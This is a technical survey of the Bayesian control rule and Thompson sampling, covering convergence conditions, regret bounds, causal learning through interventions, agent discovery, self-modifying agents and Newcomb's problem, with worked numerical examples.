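The longer 2010 paper has two misprints that can mislead readers. Its definition of consistency compares $m^*$'s policy with itself instead of with $m$'s. One equation also sets the average evidence under $m^*$'s policy to zero, which would put every mode in the core.

### The theorem and the slot machine

The theorem doesn't cover the ten-lever experiment in the same paper, because that experiment has a continuum of modes, each with prior probability zero. Ortega and Braun leave infinite sets of modes to future work and suggest dividing a continuum into regions whose members behave alike.

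Even with finitely many modes, a noisy slot machine violates boundedness. The following calculation isn't in either paper. In the example with two machines, each pull changes the evidence by plus or minus 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.95. Successive pulls are independent, so the standard deviation of the total after $T$ pulls is $0.95\sqrt{T}$, which is 9.5 after a hundred pulls and 95 after ten thousand. A band of 20 on either side of the average contains 96% of runs after a hundred pulls, 17% after ten thousand and about 2% after a million. Because the standard deviation keeps growing, no fixed $C$ satisfies the condition for every $T$.

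The agent finds the right lever anyway, because the average evidence grows in proportion to $T$. After ten thousand pulls, the average is about 5,490, or 58 standard deviations above zero. On this machine, the agent converges as long as the average evidence grows faster than the fluctuations around it.

The claim that the true mode keeps some weight doesn't need boundedness either. In the true environment, the reciprocal of the true mode's weight never rises on average, whatever the agent does. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the weight *ever* falls below $\varepsilon$ is then at most $\varepsilon/P(m^*)$. With two equally likely machines, for example, the true machine's weight has at most a 2% chance of ever falling below 1%. The argument also works for a countably infinite set of modes.

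Consistency fails on ordinary slot machines too. In the example with payout probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the rival that gives lever 2 a payout probability of 0.7 is in the core of the true mode, but its policy is to pull lever 2. The agent doesn't get stuck on lever 2, because as long as the rival has weight, the agent sometimes draws it, pulls lever 2 and finds that it pays only half the time. The proof relies on evidence gathered under the true mode's policy, so it doesn't account for what the agent learns by following the rival's policy.

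The agent can get stuck between two modes only if neither policy reveals the difference between them. If both specialists maximize the same expected utility, the agent loses no utility by being stuck. Each policy has the same expected utility under both hypotheses, and each is at least as good as the other under its own hypothesis, so the two must be equally good. The careless driver is a problem because he doesn't maximize the same expected utility as the skilled one. Boundedness and consistency are sufficient conditions, as the shorter paper states, though the longer 2010 paper wrongly calls them "necessary".

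### Ten equal actions in a row

Convergence can also take very long, as Ortega and Braun show with a counterexample to their rule. An agent has two actions, A and B. In environment 1, it earns a reward only after $k$ consecutive A's, and any B sends it back to the start. Environment 2 swaps A and B. Each environment has prior probability 1/2. The example works only if the agent can't see its position, since otherwise the first move would reveal the environment.

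A Bayes-optimal agent picks one action and repeats it $k$ times. Whether it gets the reward reveals which of the two environments it is in.

Under the control rule, the agent draws a mode on each turn, and the two modes recommend opposite actions. Until it completes a run of $k$ equal actions, it observes nothing that bears on the question, so both weights stay at 1/2 and its actions are fair coin tosses. Let $W_k$ be the average wait for a run of $k$ equal tosses. Once there is a run of $k-1$, the next toss either completes it or starts a new run of length one. This gives

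$$W_k=W_{k-1}+1+\tfrac12(W_k-1),\qquad\text{so}\qquad W_k=2W_{k-1}+1=2^k-1.$$

For $k=10$, the agent needs 1,023 steps on average to learn what a Bayes-optimal agent learns in ten. For $k=20$, it needs more than a million.

This qualifies Ortega and Braun's conclusion from their ten-lever experiment that the Gittins agent's active information gathering affects only the early phase. They argued that this agent and the control rule both have to wait for the same Bayesian estimates to converge. That is reasonable for slot machines, where every pull gives some evidence about the lever. Here nearly all the coin tosses are uninformative, so the early phase can outlast any practical use of the agent.

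### How long to keep a hypothesis

As a remedy, Ortega and Braun suggest drawing a mode and following it for several turns before drawing again. The next table shows the effect for $k=10$.

| Turns before a new draw | Average wait for ten equal actions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

With a new draw every five turns, for example, the agent needs two equal draws in a row, which takes three draws on average. With a new draw every ten turns, the agent matches the Bayes-optimal agent.

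The drawback of keeping a hypothesis for longer is that the agent continues to follow it after evidence against it has accumulated. On a slot machine, every pull is informative, so there is no reason to keep a hypothesis for more than one pull. The right interval depends on how long a policy takes to show results, which the designer may not know.

The required length may also change. Ortega and Braun describe an environment in which the number of equal actions needed at turn $t$ is $10\sqrt{t}$, rounded. A Bayes-optimal agent repeats one action and first meets the requirement at turn 100. An agent that redraws on every turn would need a hundred equal coin tosses by then, and more later, so its chance of ever succeeding is below one in $10^{28}$.

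If the agent redraws every ten turns, the chance is still only about 0.3%. Redrawing every hundred turns would solve this environment, but that schedule would also fail in one that requires $100\sqrt{t}$ equal actions. Ortega and Braun attribute the failure to a violation of boundedness. Consistency fails too, because an agent that uses a mode only in short stretches never gathers evidence against the rival mode.

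### What a slot-machine player can lose

Later work mostly measures *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy for the true environment. If total regret grows more slowly than the number of turns, the average regret per turn goes to zero.

Russo and Van Roy (2014), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling*, relate regret to how much the agent learns. Let $A^*$ be the action that is really best, which the agent doesn't know. They define the *information ratio* on a turn as

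$$\Gamma_t=\frac{(\text{expected regret on turn } t)^2}{\text{expected information gained about } A^* \text{ on turn } t}.$$

A small ratio means that the agent can lose a lot on a turn only if it learns a lot. The total information it can gain about $A^*$ is at most the entropy $H(A^*)$ of its initial beliefs about which action is best. If the ratio never exceeds $\bar\Gamma$, the expected regret over $T$ turns is greatest when the agent gains this information in equal portions, which gives the bound

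$$\mathbf{E}[\text{Regret}(T)]\leq\sqrt{\bar\Gamma\,H(A^*)\,T}.$$

For Thompson sampling with rewards between 0 and 1, they prove that the ratio is at most half the number of actions. One step of the proof uses the independence that also justifies interventions. The action alone gives no information about $A^*$, so the agent learns only from the outcome.

With ten levers equally likely to be the best, $H(A^*)$ is $\ln 10$, or 2.30, and the bound over a thousand pulls is 107 rewards. If payout probabilities are uniform, as in the 2010 experiment, the best lever yields 909 rewards on average, so the guarantee is informative. It applies even though the modes form a continuum, because the only uncertainty that enters the bound is about which action is best. Prior knowledge can lower the bound, which falls to 52 if one lever has probability 0.9 of being the best and the others share the rest equally.

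These figures are averages over the prior, so they rely on the prior being right. They also rely on there being finitely many actions and on each outcome depending only on the current action. A bad pull therefore wastes one turn but has no later consequences, so no mistake is irreversible.

With infinitely many actions, $H(A^*)$ can be infinite. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis for Thompson Sampling with Many Actions* (2018) avoids this problem and gets a near-optimal bound when rewards are linear in an unknown parameter. For logistic bandits, where the parameter determines the odds of success, its analysis relies on a conjecture supported only by computation. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Logistic Bandits* (2024) uses the entropy of a rounded version of the parameter, and this entropy stays finite.

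Bounds of this type can also cover problems where the best action changes over time. In *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023), the loss per turn depends on the entropy rate of the best action, even though the agent never sees which actions were best. The entropy rate is how unpredictable the best action remains to someone who knows all the earlier best actions. The result doesn't help with the growing environment described above, where a reward depends on a long sequence of earlier actions.

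### A fresh start after every episode

Mazes and similar problems need a theory in which actions change the agent's situation. *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (Osband, Van Roy and Russo, 2013) studies Markov decision processes that run in episodes of known length $\tau$. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one complete environment from its posterior and computes the best policy for it. It follows that policy until the episode ends.

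Given the history, the drawn environment has the same probability distribution as the true one. The best achievable value in the drawn environment is therefore, on average, the same as the best achievable value in the true one. This means that the agent's expected regret equals the average amount by which its drawn model *overrates* the policy it is about to follow. To be badly wrong about a policy, the model must be wrong about states that the policy visits, and visiting them corrects the model. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Osband and colleagues bound the expected regret by a constant times

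$$\tau S\sqrt{AT\log(SAT)}.$$

The bound is loose, so its dependence on the square root of $T$ matters more than its exact value. With the constant from the paper's appendix, a problem with ten states, two actions and ten-turn episodes must run for about 12 million turns before the bound falls below the largest possible loss.

In a standard simulation called RiverSwim, an agent moves along a chain of six states. Swimming left, with the current, always works and earns a small reward at the left end. Swimming right often fails, but the reward at the right end is much larger, so the agent has to persist, as in the counterexample with $k$ equal actions. Over 10,000 turns with 20-turn episodes, posterior sampling had a total regret of 69, against 1,260 for UCRL2, an "optimistic" method that assumes poorly known actions are as good as the data allow. Posterior sampling also did better in randomly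 generated environments, but the experimenters drew those from the prior that the method itself used.

The theorem requires every episode to start from the same distribution of states. An agent that ruins one episode is reset for the next and keeps what it has learned, so no mistake lasts longer than $\tau$ turns. Osband and colleagues also tried a version without resets, which the theorem doesn't cover. It draws a new environment whenever the agent's visits to some state-action pair have doubled. It did well in simulation, with a regret of 106 on RiverSwim against 3,640 for UCRL2.

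Like the bound for slot machines, this one averages over the prior. *A Provably Efficient Model-Free Posterior Sampling Method for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that a modified method can match the guarantees of optimistic algorithms for each fixed environment, in a wide range of episodic problems. The result covers how much data the method needs but not how fast it runs, because the amount of computation needed to draw the samples is unknown.

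### General environments and traps

Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016) drop nearly all of these restrictions in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*. They allow any countable set of environments that contains the true one. The agent may be unable to see the full state, and the environment never resets. They do without the two conditions in Ortega and Braun's theorem, which they describe as "arguably quite strong".

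Their agent values later rewards less than earlier ones and keeps each hypothesis for one *effective horizon*, the number of turns needed to cover nearly all of the discounted value. If each turn counts 1% less than the one before, 99% of the value lies in the first 459 turns. The agent requires a slightly larger share of the value each time, so the horizon gradually lengthens.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected difference between the agent's value and the best achievable value goes to zero. They don't prove that the agent's actions converge to a particular policy. They don't need consistency for this result because two policies of equal value count as equally good.

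The convergence holds on average but not in every run. In a counterexample by Leike and colleagues, a path to a better reward may open at any future time or never, so the agent has to keep checking. Each time it sets out to check, it follows its hypothesis for a second step when it should already have turned back. With a discount factor of 0.9, it loses a tenth of the value it could still earn. These detours become rare but never stop. Leike and colleagues expect that redrawing the hypothesis on every turn would solve the problem, at least with suitable discounting, but this also makes the rule slow in the example with $k$ equal actions.

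The proof that regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than time, uses a further assumption, *recoverability*. Suppose an agent follows the worst possible policy until turn $t$ and then switches to the best one. The environment is recoverable if, as $t$ grows, the value the agent can still get approaches what it would have had by following the best policy from the start. Without this assumption, an agent can fall into a trap, and no method can guarantee sublinear regret in every environment. Recoverability is a strong assumption under ordinary geometric discounting, because the horizon stays fixed and the environment would have to allow faster and faster recovery. It is more plausible under discounting with a growing horizon. Because the set of environments can be so large, neither result bounds how long convergence takes.

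The guarantee about value does hold in environments with traps, but Leike and colleagues advise caution in interpreting it, because once an agent is in a trap, all its actions are equally bad and therefore optimal. Worse, an agent with this guarantee has to explore every trap, in case one of them leads to high reward.

The growing environment shows how little the guarantee can mean. At turn 10,000, a reward requires a run of a thousand identical actions. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent at the start of that run values the reward at no more than 0.00004 of its full value. An agent that has never earned anything is then nearly optimal by this standard, because it has almost nothing left to gain.

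### The comparison with Bayes-optimal control

A Bayes-optimal agent avoids the delay with $k$ equal actions, but it lacks the long-run guarantee. Leike and colleagues cite a result by Laurent Orseau that Bayes-optimal agents in general don't become optimal in the true environment, however long they run. The agent explores only as long as its prior makes exploring worthwhile, so a bad prior can keep it on a poor policy permanently. Pareto optimality is a weaker standard, which requires only that no other policy does at least as well in all environments and better in one. But *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that every policy meets it in this general setting, so it doesn't help choose between them.

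Thompson sampling sometimes explores far too much. In an example adapted from Leike and colleagues, lever 1 always pays 0.999. Exactly one of 100 other levers pays 1 and the rest pay nothing, but the agent doesn't know which is the good one. Over a hundred pulls, a Bayes-optimal agent uses only lever 1 and loses 0.1 in total compared with always pulling the good lever. Thompson sampling never pulls lever 1, because it isn't the best lever under any hypothesis. It tries the others one by one until it finds the good one, and loses about 50 on average.

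Like drug C in the earlier doctor example, lever 1 is the sensible choice that no specialist recommends. If a wrong lever also broke the machine for good, Thompson sampling would break it on the first pull with probability 0.99. The bounds of Russo and Van Roy and of Osband and colleagues rest on assumptions that exclude such a machine. The theorem about value covers it, but only because no policy can do better once the machine is broken.

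A designer can close the gap by adding a mode whose hypothesis is the mixture of all the environments. The specialist for that mode is the Bayes-optimal agent, which pulls lever 1. Leike and colleagues point out that when the set of environments contains its own mixture, the weight of that mode never changes. If its prior weight is close to one, Thompson sampling therefore follows the Bayes-optimal policy most of the time. But the designer then has to compute that policy, which Ortega and Braun introduced their rule to avoid.

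## How an agent can learn what its actions cause

Ortega argues that Bayesian probability theory can describe a passive observer, but that it needs causal interventions to describe an agent. Interventions seem to let an agent reason about its own influence on the world, which can mean three different abilities:

- telling data that the agent produced from data that the world produced
- predicting the effect of an action
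- learning which variables respond to the agent's actions at all

The Bayesian control rule assumes that the agent already knows which data it produced. The agent predicts the effects of its actions from the designer's hypotheses, and it can learn which variables respond to those actions only if the hypotheses differ on which ones do.

### Marking one's own actions

Ortega compares interventions to the immune system. Antibodies have to maintain the boundary between a body and its surroundings at the molecular level by identifying foreign bodies, even though that boundary looks obvious. An intervention similarly marks an event as the agent's own.

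Ortega and colleagues draw a closer parallel with *efference copies*, the copies of motor commands that reach the sensory system. An eye movement shifts the image on the retina, but the copy lets the brain attribute the shift to the movement, so the scene seems to stay still. If someone gently pushes their eyeball with a finger, the brain has issued no matching command, so the scene seems to jump.

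The brain uses its copy of a motor command to predict what the movement will feel or look like, then discounts the predicted part of the input. The control rule, by contrast, ignores only the probability of the action and learns from everything that follows. Both systems, though, need a record of the command from the moment they issue it.

An agent can't reconstruct that record from its beliefs. In Ortega's example, someone who is about to set a barometer gives "low" and "high" probability 1/2 each. After the intervention, "low" has probability 1, and the new beliefs don't include the old probability. An action is also independent of what came before it, but a variable can be independent for other reasons. The control rule therefore relies on the designer to sort the symbols into actions and observations in advance.

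### Two lights and a switch

In the slot-machine examples, the lever affects the payout under every hypothesis, so the agent doesn't have to learn the direction of influence. It learns how often each lever pays, which is enough to predict the effect of a pull.

In *Bayesian Causal Induction*, Ortega (2011) treats the direction of causation as unknown. He imagines a device with a green light and a red light that tend to be on or off together, either because green causes red or because red causes green. A switch lets the agent turn the green light on or off, or leave it undisturbed.

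Let $X$ be the green light and $Y$ the red one, where 1 means "on". Suppose each light is on half the time and the two agree with probability 0.8. If $X$ causes $Y$, a fair coin toss determines $X$, and $Y$ then takes the same value with probability 0.8. If $Y$ causes $X$, the roles are reversed.

A single causal graph can't represent this problem, because its arrows must have a direction before anyone can compute the effect of an intervention. Ortega instead uses a probability tree, an idea he takes from Glenn Shafer. The tree branches first on the hypothesis, and $X$ gets its value before $Y$ on one branch and after $Y$ on the other. This order is causal, so it needn't match the order in which the agent sees the lights. To represent a flip of the switch, Ortega finds every point in the tree where $X$ gets its value and gives the chosen value probability one.

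| Event | Probability if $X$ causes $Y$ | Probability if $Y$ causes $X$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees $X=1$ and $Y=1$ | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Agent sees $X=1$ and $Y=0$ | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Agent sets $X=1$ and sees $Y=1$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Agent sets $X=1$ and sees $Y=0$ | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Both hypotheses give each pair of values the same probability when the device runs undisturbed, so the agent can't tell which is true however long it watches. The probabilities differ once the agent uses the switch. If $Y$ causes $X$, the switch overrides the green light without affecting the red one, which is still on half the time.

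An agent that starts with probability 0.5 on each hypothesis, turns on the green light and sees the red one on should now believe that $X$ causes $Y$ with probability

$$P(X\to Y\mid do(X=1),\,Y=1)=\frac{0.8\times0.5}{0.8\times0.5+0.5\times0.5}\approx0.615.$$

If the red light is off, the probability falls to 0.1/0.35, or about 0.286. In Ortega's example, the lights agree with probability 3/4, and the red light coming on raises the probability to 3/5. Each flip is weak evidence, so even when the lights agree with probability 0.8, the agent needs roughly 20 to 25 flips to reach odds of 99 to 1.

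An agent that recorded its own flip as an observation would use the first two rows of the table, and its belief would stay at 0.5 forever. The same mistake made the naive mixture agent far too certain in the slot machine example, but here it prevents the agent from learning anything. Ortega lists as an open question whether a subject gains anything by distinguishing itself from the world, and it clearly does when learning the direction of causes.

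Ortega's barometer example shows that an agent can also learn from a variable that doesn't respond to its action. A visitor from another planet doesn't know whether the weather controls the barometer or the barometer controls the weather. In this example, a low reading usually goes with sunshine (the reverse of a real barometer). The visitor sets the reading to low, and it rains anyway. This raises the probability that the weather controls the barometer from 1/2 to 2/3. If the visitor had only observed a low reading and rain, the probability would have stayed at 1/2.

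### Which experiment to do

In 2013, Ortega and Braun applied the control rule to a version of the device that had a switch for each light. They treated each hypothesis about the causal direction as an operation mode, whose policy determined which light to set. The agent saw both lights after each action. In ten simulated runs for each direction, the agent identified the true direction with high confidence.

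The control rule learns about causes as a by-product of acting on its hypotheses, so this works only if the policies include useful experiments. Suppose the agent earns a reward when the red light is on but can switch only the green one. The specialist for "green causes red" turns the green light on. The specialist for "red causes green" can't affect the reward, so it may as well leave the switch alone, and the agent learns nothing on turns when it draws that specialist. If both specialists left the switch alone, the agent would never learn which light causes the other.

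Herlau (2022), in *Probability trees and the value of a single intervention*, estimates how much information an intervention will yield before the agent performs it, so the agent can choose the most informative one. In the example with 0.8 agreement, setting one light yields 0.073 bits on average about which light is the cause. Watching the lights without setting either yields no information. Setting both also yields none, because neither light can then respond to the other.

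### The hypotheses the designer supplies

Ortega extends the example to a second device, which has a green spinner and a red spinner that can each stop horizontally or vertically. He assumes the same law applies to both, so either green causes red in both devices or red causes green in both. The belief of 3/5 that the agent reached by turning on the green light then applies to the spinners too, although the agent has never touched them.

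The designer's assumption makes this extrapolation possible. If the designer also allows the direction to differ between devices and treats all four combinations as equally likely, an experiment with the lights provides no evidence about the spinners. Ortega concedes that what an agent can discover depends on the constraints on its hypotheses and the interventions available to it. He cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's slogan "no causes in, no causes out", and leaves open where the constraints should come from.

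An agent can become confident in a false hypothesis if it hasn't considered the true one. Suppose that a hidden timer drives both lights and neither affects the other, but the agent considers only the original two hypotheses. When it sets the green light, the red one matches it half the time. After twenty flips with ten matches, the agent assigns odds of 87 to 1 that red causes green. If it could also set the red light, it would find that the green one doesn't respond either. Equal numbers of the two experiments would, on average, bring the odds back to even, leaving the agent undecided between two false hypotheses.

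Adding the hypothesis "neither causes the other" fixes this only if the agent has both switches. With the green switch alone, the new hypothesis makes the same predictions as "red causes green".

### When the motor fails

These calculations also assume that the device carries out every action as the agent chose it. This assumption fails if the green switch is dead, because the lights then run undisturbed whatever the agent does.

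If the switch is dead, an agent that turns it on and then looks only at the red light will see that light on half the time. After twenty flips and ten red lights, the agent reaches the same 87 to 1 odds that red causes green, even if green really causes red, because it can't tell a dead switch from a working one that has no effect on the red light.

Checking whether the green light is on can make things worse. Suppose the agent discards every trial in which green stays off and treats the rest as successful interventions. In the trials it keeps, the red light is on 80% of the time, whether green causes red or red causes green. If red is on in sixteen of twenty such trials, the agent calculates odds of 47 to 1 that green causes red. The correct odds are even, because the agent has only observed the lights.

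As with the robot whose arm can slip, the agent should intervene on the command and condition on the response. The hypotheses must also include a dead switch, say with prior probability 0.1. If the agent commands "on" and both lights are on, the probability that green causes red rises to 0.608 instead of 0.615. If the green light stays off, the agent knows that the switch is dead and that the trial provides no evidence about the causal direction. The control rule can therefore handle a motor failure that the designer has foreseen.

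*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) also separates the choice from its execution. In one example, a mouse on ice chooses to go left or right but slips the other way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so choosing right finds it with probability 0.7. The mouse would do better to choose left if it slipped three quarters of the time. In another example, a human can override an agent's decisions, and the agent's best policy depends on how the human overrides them.

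### Finding the boundary by experiment

Kenton and colleagues also address how to identify the agent, which Ortega and Braun's model leaves to the designer. They define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat alone is not an agent by this definition, because it would keep running the heater even if someone had converted the heater into a cooler. But a designer who knew about the conversion would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process counts as an agent. For the same reason, they usually regard the process that trains a reinforcement learning system as an agent, but not the fixed policy it produces.

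An agent that runs the control rule should pass this test without its designer's help, at least for changes that its hypotheses cover. If someone swaps the levers before the first pull, the agent learns to pull the other one.

Kenton and colleagues turn the definition into a procedure by giving every variable a second variable for its *mechanism*, the rule by which it responds to its direct causes. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time and checks which other mechanisms adapt. If the mouse knows that the cheese has moved, its decision rule changes. The rule stops responding to the cheese's position if the mouse's choice no longer affects where it ends up, so the choice is a decision made for its downstream effects. The rule also stops responding to the ice if the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, so reaching a particular square is only a means to the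 goal of getting the cheese.

They prove that the procedure correctly identifies the decisions, the goals and which of them belong to the same agent, given unlimited experimental data and five assumptions:

- Each agent's decisions and goals form one connected group, separate from every other agent's, with at least one of each.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter changes.
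- Agents break ties between equally good decision rules in a fixed order.
- Only decisions have mechanisms that adapt for the sake of a goal.
- The experimenter can make any variable follow any deterministic function of its direct causes.

When a robot and the human it assists share one goal, the first assumption fails and the procedure merges them into one agent. The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. If the model omits a decision but includes its immediate effects, the procedure labels those effects as decisions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the procedure can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables and none in essentially the same model without them. The paper proposes measuring how goal-directed a system is instead of giving a yes-or-no answer.

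So an experimenter can partly discover the boundary, but only within a chosen set of variables. An agent would find it hard to run the procedure on itself, because it would have to alter its own decision rule and the mechanisms around it. The control rule does less, but an agent using it can learn which limbs it controls if its hypotheses differ over which movements follow its commands. The agent still has to know which signals are its commands.

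### What competent behaviour implies

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent which performs well under enough changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Training an agent to perform this well therefore does not avoid causal hypotheses altogether.

In one setting, an agent makes a single decision to maximize a known utility. An experimenter makes local interventions, which change a variable in a way that does not depend on the others, for example by fixing it or shifting its value. The experimenter may also choose among interventions at random, with known probabilities. The agent knows what the experimenter has done but gets no further training.

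The proof works by finding the points where the agent's choice changes. Suppose the agent wins a dollar for correctly guessing whether the red light is on. The experimenter forces the red light off with probability $r$, and otherwise turns the green light on and leaves the red one alone. If green causes red, the red light is on with probability $0.8(1-r)$, so an optimal agent guesses "on" until $r$ reaches 0.375 and "off" after that. If red causes green, the probability is $0.5(1-r)$, so the agent guesses "off" as soon as $r$ is above zero. So an observer can work out the direction and strength of the influence from the agent's guesses.

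Their main theorem generalizes this example. Given an optimal policy for every mixture of local interventions, an observer can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that affect the utility. The theorem makes two assumptions about the task:

- The agent's decision doesn't influence any environment variable that affects the utility.
- The best policy depends on the probabilities of the environment variables, so that some changes require a different policy.

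The theorem also excludes a few finely balanced environments. For example, a variable that affects only how much the utility varies, not its average, may have no effect on the agent's choices.

Richens and Everitt extend the result to imperfect agents. If the agent's expected utility is always within $\delta$ of the best possible, the observer can recover an approximate model. For small $\delta$, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to $\delta$, and weak causal links may be missing. They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model can be used to find policies with low regret.

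The theorem concerns how variables in the environment affect one another, because the first assumption excludes tasks in which the agent influences the environment on the way to its goal. In the red light example, the agent's guess has no effect on the lights. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of what an agent would want to know about its own influence. Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to such tasks, since they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs, but they don't prove that it does. *Math for AI safety* (2026) restates the theorem with the same restriction.

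*General agents contain world models* (2025) deals more directly with the effects of an agent's own actions. Its main theorem shows that if an agent can achieve a wide range of multi-step goals, an observer can use its policy to estimate the probability that each action leads from one state to another. For example, an agent may have to choose between aiming for at least $k$ wins in 100 pulls of a lever and aiming for fewer than $k$. If each pull wins with probability 0.75, a capable agent switches from the first goal to the second when $k$ goes from 75 to 76, so an observer can estimate the probability from where the switch happens.

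The paper also proves that an optimal agent that cares only about the next step needs no such model. To win a single pull, it only has to know which lever is better. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about short-sighted goals. For the positive result, it requires the agent's regret to be small only on average, not in the worst case. An observer can then recover the probabilities of each action's outcomes, but not what would have happened on a particular turn if the agent had acted differently.

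All these results assume an agent that already performs well, so they don't explain how it acquired its model. The control rule instead starts with models that the designer supplies. The theorems suggest that a broadly competent agent needs a causal model, though it may learn that model in training rather than receive it as a list of hypotheses.

### Agents that can alter themselves

An agent's actions can also change its own program. Ortega and Braun's model has no variable for the program, because the specialists' policies and the rule for combining them stay fixed and only the weights change.

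If the agent rewrites its program using only its recorded history and its own random numbers, it can keep treating its actions as interventions. But if a technician who knows which slot machine is present secretly rewires the agent to pull the better lever, its pulls become evidence of which machine it faces. The agent misses that evidence, like the robot with the unrecorded heat reflex.

The bigger problem is that the agent can choose alterations that harm it. Suppose the slot machine has a button that pays one cent, doesn't use up a turn, and makes the agent keep its current operation mode forever. The specialist for either machine presses the button, because it already knows the best lever for its machine and loses nothing by sticking with it. An agent following the control rule therefore presses the button at once, whichever mode it draws, and half the time it is permanently stuck with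 the wrong lever.

If a win pays a dollar, a Bayes-optimal agent refuses the cent even with only two pulls left, because what it learns on the first pull raises its expected payout on the second from 50 to 62.5 cents. The control rule does not count that gain, because none of its specialists has anything to learn.

An agent may also benefit from having a particular decision rule, apart from the actions it takes. In an example by Kenton and colleagues, a red agent's choice affects a blue agent's utility but not the red agent's own, while the blue agent's choice affects the red agent's utility. The red agent's decision rule still affects its own utility, because the blue agent adapts to that rule. Their procedure for identifying agents fails to recognize the red agent as one, and their assumptions exclude agents that pick a rule for its effect on others. A decision rule has the same kind of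 influence when the environment predicts what the agent will do.

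## Whether one's own action can be evidence

Ortega and Braun write that inference from one's own actions leads to paradoxes, citing a 1969 paper by the philosopher Robert Nozick. That paper introduced Newcomb's problem, in which an agent's choice seems to be evidence about something it can't affect.

The agent faces two boxes. A transparent box contains \$1,000, and an opaque one contains either \$1,000,000 or nothing. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Beforehand, a predictor put the million in the opaque box if it expected the agent to one-box, and left the box empty if it expected the agent to two-box. The agent knows all this and that the predictor is right 99% of the time.

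### Two ways to calculate expected utility

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, model such problems with a hidden state $s$ that influences both the agent's action $a$ and the outcome $e$. In Newcomb's problem, $s$ is whether the opaque box is full.

An agent following *evidential decision theory* picks the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it:

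$$\arg\max_a \sum_e P(e\mid a)\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid a)=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s\mid a).$$

An agent following *causal decision theory* picks the action with the highest expected utility when it treats the action as an intervention:

$$\arg\max_a \sum_e P(e\mid do(a))\,u(e),\qquad P(e\mid do(a))=\sum_s P(e\mid s,a)\,P(s).$$

The only difference is the last factor. The evidential agent updates its belief about the box on the action it is considering, and the causal agent doesn't.

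| | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 |
| Intervening, if the box is full with prior probability $p$ | 1,000,000$p$ | 1,000,000$p$ + 1,000 |

Conditioning favours one box by a wide margin. Intervening favours both boxes by \$1,000, whatever the value of $p$.

With these amounts, conditioning favours taking one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Everitt and colleagues therefore argue that problems with this structure are fairly common. For example, employers try to predict whether their employees are trustworthy, and someone who has an AI's source code may be able to predict it much better than that.

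### What kind of paradox this is

Both calculations are internally consistent. They start from the same joint distribution over contents, choices and payouts, and Bayes' rule applies to the choice as it does to any other variable. They conflict because they follow different principles of choice. One maximizes expected utility given everything the action would reveal, and the other uses dominance, which means taking the option that pays more in every possible state. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) also presents the dilemma this way, and adds that both theories misrepresent the causal structure of the problem. Nozick's example therefore shows that people disagree about how to use evidence from their own actions, but not that inferring from it is logically inconsistent.

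An agent that already knows what it will do faces a logical difficulty. If it is certain it will one-box, it gives two-boxing probability zero, so the probability of a full box given two-boxing is zero divided by zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that an ideal Bayesian agent that knows its own program can hardly avoid this problem, because it gives probability one to every logical truth, including what its program will output.

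Everitt and colleagues avoid the division by zero by requiring the agent's model to give every action a nonzero probability. But the estimate for an action that the agent almost certainly won't take then depends on what the model assumes would cause the agent to take it. If a committed one-boxer could take both boxes only by a slip of the hand that no predictor could foresee, then the model's estimate is that the opaque box would probably be full even if the agent took both.

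### The premise that a predictor breaks

The argument for interventions rests on the assumption that an agent chooses using only its history and its own random numbers, so its action is independent of the hidden variable. In Newcomb's problem, the agent meets this assumption because it hasn't seen inside the box. Yet its action is not independent of the hidden variable, the contents of the box, because the predictor has studied the agent's program, and the program influences both the contents and the choice.

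In the earlier algebra, the agent's choice rule $Q$ didn't depend on the environment $m$, so its factors cancelled out of Bayes' rule. Here the prior over $m$ depends on $Q$. An agent that is unsure of its own rule learns about the rule from its action, and therefore about the box.

If the agent does know its rule, whether its action is evidence depends on what the predictor knows. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability 0.7, and the predictor knows this number but can't foresee the random draw. The draw then gives no further information about the box's contents, so the agent can safely treat it as an intervention. The agent's choice of 0.7 is still evidence, because the contents depend on that number. If the predictor can also foresee the draw, the draw is evidence too.

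A copy of the agent creates the same kind of link. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a program each choose to cooperate or defect. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Given identical inputs, the copies will make the same choice, although neither causes the other's choice. *Embedded Agency* mentions the idea that an agent should treat exact copies as entirely under its "logical control". Everitt and colleagues concede that their causal graphs leave out this link because it is logical, not causal.

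### The case for each theory

The simplest argument for one-boxing is that one-boxers end up richer. Everitt and colleagues judge decision procedures by this standard, since they think a procedure should get the most utility even if its decisions look crazy.

Defenders of two-boxing reply that the money is already in the box or it isn't. A friend who could see into the opaque box would advise the agent to take both boxes, whatever was inside. On this view, the predictor has rewarded people for being the kind who one-box, and a two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty would have had \$1,000 less by taking only that box. In a 2009 survey of philosophers that Everitt and colleagues cite, 31.4% favoured two-boxing and 21.3% one-boxing.

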